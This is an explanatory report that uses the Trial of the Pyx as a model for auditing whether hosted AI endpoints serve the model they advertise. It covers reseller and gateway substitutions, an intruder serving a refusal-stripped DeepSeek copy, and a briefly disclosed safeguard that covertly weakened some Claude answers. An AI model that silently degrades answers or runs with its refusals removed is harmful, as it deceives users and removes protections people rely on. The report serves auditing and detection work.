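# The Trial of the Pyx as a model for verifying which AI model is being served

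## How coins are tried at the Pyx, and how a hosted AI model is sold

The Trial of the Pyx is a yearly legal proceeding in London in which a jury of goldsmiths tests a sample of new British coins for weight, size and metal content. The pyx is the locked chest in which the Royal Mint keeps the sample coins until the trial. English kings ordered such trials in the Middle Ages, and the *Coinage Act 1971* now requires one in every year in which the Mint issues coins.

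A hosted AI model is a language model that a company, the provider, runs on its own computers and sells over the internet. Customers send text to an endpoint, which is a network address together with a model name, and receive text back. They pay for the model they named, but the provider decides which model runs, and customers cannot look inside its machines. People who took silver coins in payment in the 13th century had a similar problem, because they could not see how much silver a coin held. To solve this, the Crown had people from outside the mint test a sample of coins against a fixed standard. How well the same procedure would work for hosted models is an open question.

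### One coin's way through the trial

A gold coin that the Royal Mint struck in 2025 at Llantrisant, near Cardiff, could be picked for the Trial of the Pyx. Under *The Trial of the Pyx Order 1998*, the Mint's deputy master, who is its chief executive, must set aside sample coins at random from those ready for issue. The rate for gold is now one coin in 10,000; it was one in 2,000 before *The Trial of the Pyx (Amendment) Order 2016*. Small issues are sampled too, because since *The Trial of the Pyx (Amendment) Order 2012* the Mint must set aside at least ten coins of each denomination, or three for coins that weigh a kilogram or more.

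Mint staff set aside one coin in 10,000, seal these coins in bags of 50, and lock the bags in pyx boxes until the trial. The Royal Mint's *Trial of the Pyx Since 1282* traces this routine back to the reign of Henry III. The 2026 trial opened on 10 February at Mansion House because the usual venue, Goldsmiths' Hall, was being refurbished. The Mint submitted 7,838 coins (Singla, 2026, *Trial of the Pyx held at Mansion House*).

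The jury consists of at least six members of the Goldsmiths' Company, the City of London's guild of gold and silver workers, or other competent people. A senior judge, the King's Remembrancer, swears them in and presides. According to *Trial of the Pyx* (Grice, 2016), each juror opens a packet, counts the coins, drops one into a copper bowl and puts the rest into a wooden one. The count must match the number the Mint has declared. Machines count the small denominations, which are the most numerous, while jurors supervise.

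The 49 coins in the wooden bowl get a first check, mainly of their weight. The coin in the copper bowl goes to the London Assay Office, the Goldsmiths' Company's testing laboratory, for detailed analysis. At 50 coins per packet, 7,838 coins fill at least 157 packets, so at least 157 coins, or about 2 percent of the sample, get the detailed analysis.

Jurors do much of the weighing in bulk, checking whether a group of gold coins "on the whole" has the right weight, although they may also weigh and test as many single coins as they see fit. Gold coins in a copper bowl then undergo an assay, a measurement of how much precious metal a sample contains. An alloy's fineness is its share of precious metal by weight; sterling silver, for example, has a fineness of 0.925. For gold, the procedure in the 1998 Order is to melt the selected coins of one type into an ingot and compare it with a trial plate,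 an official piece of metal of known composition. The metal then goes back to Llantrisant, where workers melt it down for new coins, according to the Royal Mint's *Trial of the Pyx*.

No mint can strike every coin perfectly, so the law permits a certain deviation from the standard, known as the remedy. The jury decides whether the coins fall within the remedy and must state the amount of any variation from the standard. Every juror signs the written verdict. The King's Remembrancer pronounced the latest verdict on 7 May 2026, and it was positive for all 7,838 coins. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, as Master of the Mint, is responsible for the outcome (Goldsmiths' Company, *Chancellor receives positive Verdict at Mansion House*, 2026).

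By then the gold coin no longer exists. Buyers have the other 9,999 coins it represented, and no juror has handled them. How much confidence the verdict gives in those coins depends on whether the sample was drawn at random from the same production.

### What the trial protected against

Sources differ on when the trial began. Stigler (1996), in *Statistics and the Question of Standards*, dates the first system of this kind to as early as 1150. The Goldsmiths' Company dates the trial to 1248, when Henry III sent a writ ordering the mayor and citizens of London to choose 12 "discreet and lawful men" and 12 goldsmiths. This group was to examine the country's money under oath together with the Barons of the Exchequer, the officials in charge of royal finance. Edward I ordered a further assay by a writ of 1282, and the Royal Mint Museum dates independent checking of the coinage from "at least"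 that year.

In those centuries a coin's value lay in its metal. Stigler describes a mint that exchanged coins for ingots from the king, the barons and others. A dishonest or careless mint could return less precious metal than it received by striking the coins too light or by adding too much cheap metal to the alloy. Weighing every coin was too much work, and testing a coin's fineness destroyed it, so only a sample was tested.

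The standard for a coin's weight needed an upper limit as well as a lower one. Coins that were too light cheated the people who had supplied the metal, and could make the public unwilling to accept the coinage. Coins that were too heavy disappeared from circulation, Stigler explains, because merchants picked them out, melted them and had the metal coined again at a profit.

*Query regarding the master's liability for pyx trial results*, which Newton and the Mint has put online, describes an older arrangement under which the master of the Mint made each pound of sterling silver into 62 shillings. Of these, 60 went to the person who had brought the silver and two to the king. Making exactly 62 was impracticable, so if the trial showed that the master had made more or fewer, he settled the difference with the king. Checking was worthwhile because a master who cut 63 shillings from the pound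 would have produced an extra shilling from every pound of silver, while making each coin only about 1.6 percent lighter, a difference few people would notice in the hand.

Most British coins are now accepted at face value whatever metal they contain, though buyers of gold, silver and platinum bullion coins still pay for the metal. Grice compares the modern ceremony to quality control. The ceremony is also no longer the main safeguard, because the Mint tests its coins continually during production, as the Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office's *Trial of the Pyx* notes.

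### One request to a hosted model

To get an answer from Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, a customer's program sends a provider a request with the model's name, some text (the prompt) and a few settings. The "405B" in the name refers to the model's roughly 405 billion weights, the numbers set during training that define the model. The provider, which may be the developer that trained the model or a different company that rents out computing power, has loaded a copy of some set of weights onto its servers.

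The provider's software splits the prompt into short pieces of text called tokens. A common word is often one token, but a rare one may be several. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete, which is why replies often appear on the screen a piece at a time.

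The amount of randomness depends on a setting, the temperature. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of drawing it is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Imagine a vocabulary of only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At 0.5 they are about 87, 12 and 2 percent, and as the temperature approaches zero the first token wins practically every time. At ordinary settings, then, a customer who sends the same prompt twice will usually get two different replies from the same model. A difference between two replies is no evidence that anything has changed.

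Providers commonly charge by the token, at a rate that depends on the model name in the request. Their costs depend on the model that actually ran, and large models cost more to run than small ones. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gives providers a reason to answer with a cheaper model than the customer ordered. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider charges $3 per million tokens for a model that costs it $2 to run, and has a substitute that costs $0.50. If it sends a share ρ of requests to the substitute, it saves ρ × $1.50 per million tokens. At ρ = 0.2, four replies in five are still genuine, and its margin rises from $1.00 to $1.30. The extra 30 cents corresponds to the mint master's 63rd shilling.

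Providers may also substitute models for reasons other than greed. Cai and colleagues describe providers that reroute requests when the right model is overloaded. Either way, the customer is misinformed, and a researcher who publishes measurements of the named model may have measured another one.

The substitute can be a smaller model from the same family, such as the 70-billion-weight Llama in place of the 405-billion one, or a model from a different developer. It can also be a quantized copy of the right model, which is cheaper to run because its weights are stored with fewer bits. Storing 405 billion weights at 8 bits each instead of 16 reduces the memory they take up from 810 gigabytes to 405, so the provider needs fewer chips. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so the weights have to be rounded. If the values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, rounding can change a weight by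 up to about 0.004. Practical schemes choose the range more cleverly, but the weights still change a little, and so do the probabilities of the tokens. Cai and colleagues count a quantized copy as a substitute if the provider has advertised the original. This case is harder to judge than the others because the quantized copy keeps much of the original's ability.

### Why the customer sees only text

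Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Many providers can sell access to the same open-weight model, such as Llama, and a suspicious customer with enough hardware can run a copy to compare its behavior with the provider's. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights to themselves or share them only with chosen partners, so outsiders have no copy for comparison. Of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, eight offered open models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere did not.

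Customers cannot inspect the copy of the model on the provider's servers, even when the weights are public. They receive the text of the reply, usually with a few labels. One label may give the model's name, but the provider's software sets it and can put any name there.

Some providers also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to tokens. These reveal much more about the model than the words do. In the same survey, seven of the 11 providers returned them for at least one token at each step, and four returned none. Providers can also reduce access. After researchers found that they could reconstruct a model's complete set of token scores using a setting that lets customers raise or lower individual scores, several large providers removed or restricted the setting.

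### The question, and the parts that correspond

Can an outsider, by sending requests and testing the replies, show that the named model produced them? Cai and colleagues put this as a statistical hypothesis. Write P_spec(y | x) for the probability that the specified model returns the reply y to the prompt x, and P_actual(y | x) for the same probability at the provider's endpoint. The provider is honest if

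P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x)

for all the prompts x that the auditor might draw, and a substitution has occurred if the two differ for some of them. A single reply can hardly ever settle the matter, since both models might have produced it. Many replies together can show a difference in the probabilities, much as a bulk weighing can show that a mint is striking light coins. Such a test can go wrong in two ways. It can flag an honest provider, and the probability of that is its false-alarm rate. It can also miss a dishonest one; the probability that it catches a provider that does substitute is its power.

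The main difference between the two cases is that an assayer can directly measure the metal in a coin, which is what the law regulates, but an auditor cannot inspect the weights of a hosted model. The auditor sees only the model's replies and must use them to infer which model is being served.

With that reservation, the parts of the two procedures match fairly well. Cai and colleagues define the test for models in terms of samples and a reference. The table's part-by-part comparison with the coin trial is largely this report's own inference.

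| Part | Trial of the Pyx | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The legal weight and fineness, with a trial plate for comparison | A reference model: a trusted copy of the advertised model, or a trusted record of its outputs |
| Sample | Coins that the Mint picks at random and locks in the pyx | Replies to probes, the requests that an auditor sends in order to test the endpoint |
| Test | Counting, weighing and assay | Statistical comparison of the replies with those of the reference model |
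| Remedy | The deviation from the standard that the law permits in a coin | An allowance for the small differences that arise in honest serving |
| Judge | A jury of goldsmiths, with the King's Remembrancer presiding | An auditor who is independent of the provider |

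## Cases of models replaced or changed behind an unchanged name

An auditor who finds that an endpoint's replies differ from the reference model's cannot tell from that alone why they differ. In cases from 2024 to 2026, the causes included a break-in, resellers who apparently delivered models other than the ones they sold, replacements that the developer had announced, routine updates and software faults. Some changed nearly every reply, while others affected only a few kinds of request, which an auditor could easily have failed to send.

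### An intruder at Prime Intellect

Prime Intellect rents out computing power and runs open-weight models for customers. One of its endpoints serves DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a 552-billion-weight model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in September 2026. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026), an unauthorized party replaced a deployment behind this endpoint at 01:24 UTC on 8 November. The replacement stayed in service for a little over 53 hours, until 06:35 UTC on 10 November.

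The intruder did not have to train anything, because anyone could download the substitute's weights. The substitute was an "abliterated" copy of the same model, meaning one modified to refuse few or no requests. The intruder did not change the tokenizer, the chat template (the format that marks who is speaking) or the serving configuration.

Prime Intellect later tested the modified weights. Scores did not change on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, or on τ-bench, which measures how well a model uses tools in simulated customer service. However, refusals of harmful requests fell to nearly zero.

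| Set of harmful requests | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

An auditor who graded the endpoint on exam questions could have sent thousands of them without noticing the substitution. Two harmful requests would almost have been enough to detect it. The original model answers about 2 percent of JailbreakBench prompts, so the chance that it answers two randomly chosen ones is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. The substitute answers both about 98 percent of the time. Similarly, weighing a coin doesn't reveal poor silver if the coin has its full weight, but an assay does.

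That calculation assumes that every request reached the substitute. The intruder replaced "a deployment" behind the endpoint, and if others shared the load, some customers kept getting the original. At a substitution rate of ρ, the expected share of refusals on JailbreakBench is

0.98 × (1 − ρ) + 0.01 × ρ = 0.98 − 0.97ρ

With ρ at 0.1 this comes to about 88 percent, and the auditor would have to tell 88 refusals in a hundred from 98.

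The Pyx guarded against cheating by the mint master, whereas here the seller was also a victim, and its staff presumably believed the label on the endpoint. Prime Intellect keeps no request logs, so it could not check the replies itself. It contacted the affected customers, advised those who depended on the model's refusals to review their own outputs from those days, and published its notice on 19 November, nine days after the substitution ended.

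### Resellers that apparently sold one model and served another

Some developers do not offer their models in every country. Customers in China, Russia and Iran, for instance, cannot reach OpenAI's endpoints directly, so resellers sell them access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services "shadow APIs". The reseller sells access under the official model's name, uses its own credentials, and does not document where it sends the requests.

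Zhang and colleagues looked for such services in the published code of papers from two large 2024 conferences. They found 92 projects that called hosted language models, 21 of which used at least one reseller. They then searched GitHub for the resellers' addresses and ended up with 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time the audit was written up.

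The tests covered only three services, labelled A, E and H, between September and December 2025. The auditors bought access to eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each service, for a total of 24 endpoints. They ran a fingerprinting tool, LLMmap, which sends fixed questions and picks the known model whose replies are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the tool picked a different model from the one the service claimed to sell. At three more, it picked the right model, but the replies were unusually far from the official ones.

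The 11 failures are a mixed lot:

| Model on sale | Closest match | Service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | A, E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open model | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek version | A |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | H |
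| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | A, E |

Only the four matches with small open models look like a cheap model sold as an expensive one. In another four cases, the customer seems to have received a larger or newer model than the one ordered. The seller could still have profited from such a substitution, since service A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

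The two DeepSeek-Reasoner cases may not involve different weights. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) shows that from August 2025 the names DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat referred to the same model with and without "thinking", the long intermediate reasoning the model writes before it answers. A reseller could have produced this mismatch by turning thinking off. Customers would still have been much worse off. Service A's accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, was 38.89 percentage points below the official endpoint's.

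Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on six endpoints of their own, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. It had a false-alarm rate of 3 percent and missed 5 percent of the substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised model would produce less than one false alarm on average, so chance does not explain the 11 alarms.

Individual matches can still be wrong, and the two for GPT-5 look doubtful. Accuracy on AIME at those endpoints fell by only 2.22 to 7.78 points. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about as small as GLM-4-9B, solved 3.33 percent of the same problems when Zhang and colleagues ran it separately, so a model of this size seems unlikely to score within eight points of GPT-5. The replies were also a poor fit for the model the tool picked. Perhaps the resellers mixed several models or served one that was not on the tool's list. The case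 against GPT-4o-mini at service H is stronger, because the fingerprint, a separate statistical comparison of the replies and a sharp drop in AIME accuracy all support it.

Zhang and colleagues write that a fingerprint match "supports but does not prove" which model is running. They use the term "deceptive model claim" for a mismatch between the fingerprint and the name the model is sold under, without asserting that the operator intended the mismatch. They do not extend their results to the 14 services they left untested.

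In Zhang and colleagues' most striking result, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent on MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing exam, through Google's own endpoint and about 37 percent through all three resellers. The resellers' endpoints all passed the fingerprint test, so the gap is not evidence of a swap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the right model with its thinking switched off or cut back to save money. The resellers' scores were between 46.51 and 47.21 points lower than Google's, a narrow range for three separate businesses. A common supplier could explain the similarity, and so could some peculiarity in the test settings.

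Across the 24 endpoints, price relative to the official price did not predict the loss of accuracy, so customers could not have protected themselves by paying more.

### Ten gateways and the share of replies that match

A fingerprint gives one result for a whole endpoint, which is a problem if a provider sends only some requests to a substitute model. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, classified each reply separately. They tested ten commercial gateways, which sell many developers' models through a single account. In the gateways' public documentation, they found no disclosure of the practices the tests were designed to detect.

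Their tool, GateScope, sends 55 questions on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, recent events and geography. The model must list its reasoning steps and final answer in a fixed format. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier on replies from 24 models at official endpoints. It attributes each reply to a model using features such as correctness, length and the number of steps. Five rounds of questions gave 275 replies per model at each gateway. The table shows, for six of the ten, the percentage of replies that the classifier attributed to the model on sale.

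| Gateway (coded name) | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official endpoints | 98 | 97 | 96 | 97 |
| b\*ie | 47 | 13 | n/a | 63 |
| o\*ub | 86 | 35 | 90 | n/a |
| a\*yi | 62 | 48 | 55 | 71 |
| l\*ub | 91 | 94 | 84 | 58 |
| o\*er | 93 | 97 | 89 | 87 |
| z\*ng | 95 | 95 | n/a | 97 |

Small gaps, such as the eight replies out of 275 that separate 97 from 94 percent, mean little. The large gaps allow a rough estimate of the substitution rate, ρ. If the classifier recognizes 97 percent of true GPT-5 replies and never mistakes a substitute for GPT-5, the share it attributes to GPT-5 is 0.97 × (1 − ρ). This gives a ρ of about 0.87 for b\*ie, 0.64 for o\*ub and 0.51 for a\*yi. These estimates are too high if the gateways also altered true GPT-5 replies, for example by adding their own instructions to the prompt or cutting answers short. Such changes affect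 the format and length of replies, so the classifier may fail to recognize the right model.

The results also vary within a single gateway. At o\*ub, most replies sold as Gemini 2.5 Pro passed, but only about a third of those sold as GPT-5 did. At l\*ub, GPT-5 looked fine but Claude Sonnet 4.0 did not. An auditor who clears one model at a gateway has therefore learned little about the others it sells.

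Lin and colleagues also tested memory, with a 25-turn conversation in which the model had to recall a name and a preference given earlier. In five runs, GPT-4o at the official endpoint passed all three checks every time. The model that a\*yi served as GPT-4o passed the first check in three runs, the second in one and the third in two. Either a weaker model was running or the gateway had dropped part of the conversation before passing it on, and the replies alone could not show which.

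Accurate billing was a poor guide to whether a gateway served the model it advertised. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged exactly what their published prices implied, including b\*ie, where fewer than half of the replies passed as GPT-4o. The largest overcharge, 62.8 percent, occurred at a gateway where 90 percent of the replies passed.

### Replacements that the developer announced

DeepSeek has replaced models openly, and it once announced a replacement and then cancelled it. When DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash on 10 September, it said that from 04:00 UTC on 14 September all requests for V4 Pro, its larger and more expensive model, would go to V4.1 Flash at the Flash price. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reported the plan the same day. DeepSeek's Change Log says the company then kept V4 Pro available with unchanged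 billing "in response to user demand". According to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), the reversal came before the routing took effect.

Users had some reason to object. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1 Flash scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, compared with 62.7 for V4 Pro. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 36.8 to V4 Pro's 42.7 when neither model could use tools. The switch would probably have helped customers who used V4 Pro for coding, but could have hurt those who used it for difficult factual questions.

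DeepSeek did go through with another replacement on 10 September. It retired V4 Flash, the smaller model of the previous generation, and V4.1 Flash now answers requests sent to the name deepseek-v4-flash. The new model is larger, with 552 billion weights against 284 billion, and costs customers less, but a statistical comparison with V4 Flash should still flag the substitution.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replaces the model only for certain requests. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happened and said it affected under 5 percent of sessions.

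Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a program calling the model receives a refusal unless its developer has asked for a fallback to another model. With a fallback, the response names the model that answered, and Anthropic bills each attempt at the rates of the model that ran it. This removes the profit from a secret substitution, but the customer still has to trust that the response names the right model.

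By August 2026, biology requests were falling back to a newer substitute, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in Anthropic's testing. Opus 5 may also hand some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

Even a trusted copy of the weights would not be a sufficient reference here. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version for selected partners, as two configurations of one model with the same weights. They differ in their safeguards. An auditor who compared Fable 5 with the bare weights would find large, intentional differences on questions about hacking.

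One safeguard in Fable 5 at first deliberately weakened answers to requests about building frontier language models without telling the user. Willison (2026) preserved the original passage from the system card, which lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small number of weights. No second model was involved, so the name on the response was accurate. Researchers protested within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic apologized the next day for "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. By 11 June the system card described an ordinary fallback to an Opus model.

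Anthropic had estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. If an auditor had sent 1,000 probes that matched the mix of ordinary traffic, the chance of triggering the safeguard even once would have been 1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 26 percent, and a single weak answer would have proved nothing. An auditor who already suspected the topic could have asked mostly about it and had a much better chance.

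### Drift and honest error

A developer can also change a model as part of routine improvement. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In May, OpenAI wrote that its offline evaluations and its trial with a small group of users had looked good, but that it had no evaluation for flattery before release. As at Prime Intellect, the usual scores did not reveal the problem because they did not measure what had changed.

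According to its Change Log, DeepSeek put a new model or version behind the name deepseek-chat 11 times between May 2024 and April 2026, starting with an update of V2 and ending with V4 Flash. Each change has a dated entry, so a customer who follows the log knows roughly what is running.

Three of those changes, on 22 September, 29 September and 1 December 2025, came during the months when Zhang and colleagues were comparing resellers with DeepSeek's official endpoint, so their reference changed during the audit. A reseller running a slightly older version of DeepSeek-Chat would have looked like a cheat. This may have happened at service A, where the closest match was the March 2025 version, but an older version of DeepSeek-Chat cannot explain the Gemma match at service H.

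Providers can also serve the right weights incorrectly. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, and within 48 hours Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, noticed that the model's reasoning sometimes broke down partway through into stray digits, malformed tokens and fragments that looked like file paths. It first saw this in its own deployment, then reproduced it at several other providers. The software that ran the model caused the fault, and the developers of two widely used serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, worked on fixes. Fireworks AI gave this account to advertise its own later launch, so it had an interest in making the early deployments look bad, though it admitted having had the same fault.

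Fireworks AI gives a simple example in which the final answer was correct and only the reasoning before it was garbled. A test that grades final answers would have passed such an endpoint, but one that compares whole replies with those of a sound reference copy would have failed it. An auditor might then have accused an honest provider of substitution.

### Which changes break the advertised claim

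商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news article that draws on the website MarkTechPost, sorts such cases by what happens to the model: substitution by another model, degradation through quantized weights, or drift under a constant name. This helps in deciding which test to run, but less in deciding who has done something wrong, because the article counts Anthropic's fallback, which the user is told about, as substitution, and a reseller's secret swap would also belong there.

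For that purpose the provider's own statements matter more. Some names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refer to one fixed version. Others refer to the newest version. DeepSeek, for example, tells customers to use deepseek-flash "to access the latest model", and on 17 October 2026 it put an updated version behind that name at the same price. Such an update is consistent with what the provider said about the name, but it would not be if the name had a fixed date. For each case above, the table shows whether the customer got what the name stood for, according to the provider's statements at the time of the request.

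| Case | What changed | Advertised claim |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, November 2026 | An intruder loaded modified weights | Broken, though the provider did not know |
| Resellers and gateways | Probably the model in some cases, the settings in others | Broken wherever another model answered |
| V4.1 Flash behind the name deepseek-v4-flash | The whole model | Kept, because DeepSeek announced it |
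| Fable 5's visible fallback | The model, for some topics | Kept, because the response names the substitute |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard, June 2026 | The quality of some answers | Broken for the users affected |
| Updates of GPT-4o and deepseek-chat | The weights | Kept, because the names did not stand for fixed versions |
| Early V4 deployments | The serving software | Broken by mistake, with the right weights |

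The hidden safeguard is the most debatable entry. Anthropic disclosed it in the system card on the day of release, which arguably gave customers notice. But the disclosure was one paragraph in a 319-page document, and a user who got a weak answer could not tell whether the model could have given a better one. The resellers' reduced thinking, if that is what happened on MedQA, is a similar case, because the right weights were running but the customer got much less than the name implied.

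A provider's claim about a model can mislead people later even if the provider kept to it. A researcher who tested deepseek-v4-flash in October 2026 and published the results under that name attributed them to a model that had been out of service for weeks, even though DeepSeek hid nothing.

An auditor cannot tell from the replies alone which row of the table a case belongs in. If the name deepseek-v4-flash now leads to V4.1 Flash, the replies should fail a comparison with V4 Flash whether or not DeepSeek has announced the change. The auditor also needs the provider's current statements. Someone who relied on DeepSeek's announcement of 10 September and compared the V4 Pro endpoint with V4.1 Flash a week later would have found a mismatch and wrongly accused DeepSeek of serving a different model from the one it sold.

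## The standard: trial plates for coins, reference copies for models

An assay at the Pyx compares two pieces of metal. In 1866 Field, the Queen's Assay Master, explained that he refined a sample, weighed the gold that remained and worked out how far it lay above or below the trial plate. If the plate is wrong, the result is wrong by the same amount. With F for fineness,

F(coin) − F(law) = [F(coin) − F(plate)] + [F(plate) − F(law)]

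The jury measures the first bracket and must assume the second is zero. An auditor who compares an endpoint with a reference model makes the same assumption about the reference.

### Who makes the plate and who keeps it

The law sets the standard as a number. In Isaac Newton's time, the required fineness was 0.9167 for gold (22 carats out of 24) and 0.925 for silver. A trial plate is a piece of metal made to that standard, usually a thin sheet from which assayers can easily cut samples. According to the Royal Mint, the series in its museum begins in 1477. A silver piece from 1279 is now thought to be an ingot made for some other purpose, though some accounts, including the London Assay Office's, name it as the oldest plate. It is over half an inch thick, unlike any other piece in the collection.

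The Newton Project's *Of the assaying of Gold and Silver, the making of indented Triall-pieces* reproduces a memorandum in which Newton, then Master of the Mint, describes how to make a trial plate. A sworn jury of craftsmen obtains refined gold, assays it to confirm it is 24 carats fine, melts it with the right amount of alloy and stirs it well. The jurors pour the metal before any alloy can evaporate, then assay samples from several places to check that the mixture is even and up to standard. Newton wrote that the plate must agree with the assay as exactly as possible, "least there be two standards".

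The Mint did not keep the plates it would be judged by. In Queen Anne's reign, according to a description of the ceremony published by the Newton Project, the Treasury held them and the Lord Treasurer had them delivered to the jury at the trial. A government body looks after them now, and Grice describes its chief executive formally handing them to the jury. Today's plates are made of pure metal, according to the London Assay Office. This presumably makes them easier to produce accurately, since they don't require an exact mixture of metals.

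### Newton and the plate that was too fine

On 21 August 1710 a jury compared Newton's gold coins with a plate from 1707 and reported that the coins were a quarter of a grain below standard. A grain here is a quarter of a carat, so pure gold is 96 grains and standard gold is 88. The deficiency, about 0.26 percent of the metal, was within the remedy (the permitted tolerance) and the coins passed, according to the Newton Project's *Catalogue Entry*. Newton was still angry. He assayed the plates himself and decided that the coins were good and the plate was too pure.

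| Gold plate | Newton's result, compared with the law | Fineness this implies | Jury's result in 1713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1660 | Standard | 0.9167 | Standard |
| 1688 | 1/6 grain too fine | 0.9184 | Standard |
| 1707 | 5/12 grain too fine | 0.9210 | Standard |

If Newton was right, a coin with exactly the legal 88 grains would appear 5/12 of a grain short against the 1707 plate. To match the plate, the Mint would have had to use more gold than the law required, at the expense of the merchants who brought the metal. Newton estimated their loss at four or five shillings on every pound weight of imported gold. If the plate had been too coarse, coins with too little gold would have passed.

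The formula also allows a check on the 1710 verdict. The jury found the coins 1/4 of a grain below the plate, and Newton found the plate 5/12 of a grain above the legal standard, so the coins were 1/6 of a grain above the legal standard. Newton gave the same figure for the 1688 plate, so perhaps the Mint had kept working to the older plate.

Newton's explanation for the error depends on what "24 carats" meant. Assayers removed the silver from a gold sample with two baths of nitric acid, and the law counted what remained as fine gold, or 24 carats. A third bath would have removed a little more, so gold could be finer than 24 carats. *Report of Sir Isaac Newton to the Lords Commissioners* gives the limit as almost half a grain above 24 carats. Standard gold is eleven parts fine gold to one part alloy, so an excess of 5/12 of a grain in the plate requires an excess of 5/11, or about 0.45, of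 a grain in the fine gold, which is just inside Newton's limit.

Such gold was available in 1707 because the jury bought it from Newton's deputy instead of refining its own. In a draft transcribed by the Newton Project, Newton writes that the jurors wondered how the deputy had made the gold so fine, but believed that no gold could be too fine. He says they used it to make the trial pieces for the coinage, but refused to accept those pieces as a standard for their own wares.

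Newton was not a neutral judge, since his own coins were on trial. On 7 August 1713 another jury assayed all three gold plates and found them all standard and in agreement, according to a record published by the Newton Project. Newton wrote that assayers reported single assays only to the nearest quarter of a grain, and that errors seldom exceeded that amount. Rounding could therefore have hidden an excess of 1/6 of a grain, but an excess of 5/12 should normally have shown up. Either Newton's assays or the jury's were inaccurate, and the goldsmiths were not neutral either, because a jury of their trade had made the plate.

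The Royal Mint Museum's *Isaac Newton* calls the 1710 judgement "mistaken", and Irvine (2024), in *The Royal Mint*, writes that Newton "managed to prove" the plate wrong. "Prove" is too strong, given the 1713 result. Newton eventually got his way when his 1718 contract with the Crown restored the older plates, as the Newton Project notes, but this did not settle whose measurements were right.

He had also drafted a petition in the name of merchants and goldsmiths, which apparently nobody submitted. The petition, in Newton and the Mint's *Two holograph drafts, written as from the Goldsmiths' Company and bullion suppliers*, asks the Treasury either to allow for the plate's error in future coining or to have a new plate made. Either remedy would work, since a known error can be subtracted. Newton worried more about an error that the jury did not report. He wrote in his memorandum that the goldsmiths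 could then "alter the Standard without Controul" every time they made a new plate.

### When the king lowered the standard

Newton could dispute the trial plate by appealing to the legal standard. But the Crown had changed that standard before, in the Great Debasement, which Henry VIII began in 1542 to raise money.

The mint contract of May 1542 called for silver coins made of ten ounces of "sterling silver" and two ounces of alloy. Sterling silver is 7.5 percent copper, so ten ounces of it contain 9.25 ounces of silver, which makes the coin 77.1 percent silver. Munro prefers this figure in *The Coinages and Monetary Policies of Henry VIII (r 1509–47)*, and explains that some historians arrived at 83.3 percent by taking the ten ounces to be pure silver. On another reading, the mint was to replace two ounces of the silver in twelve ounces of ordinary sterling with alloy, which gives 75.8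 percent. The historian Christopher Challis chose this figure and suggested that the wording may have been deliberately ambiguous, to hide how much silver the Crown was taking out.

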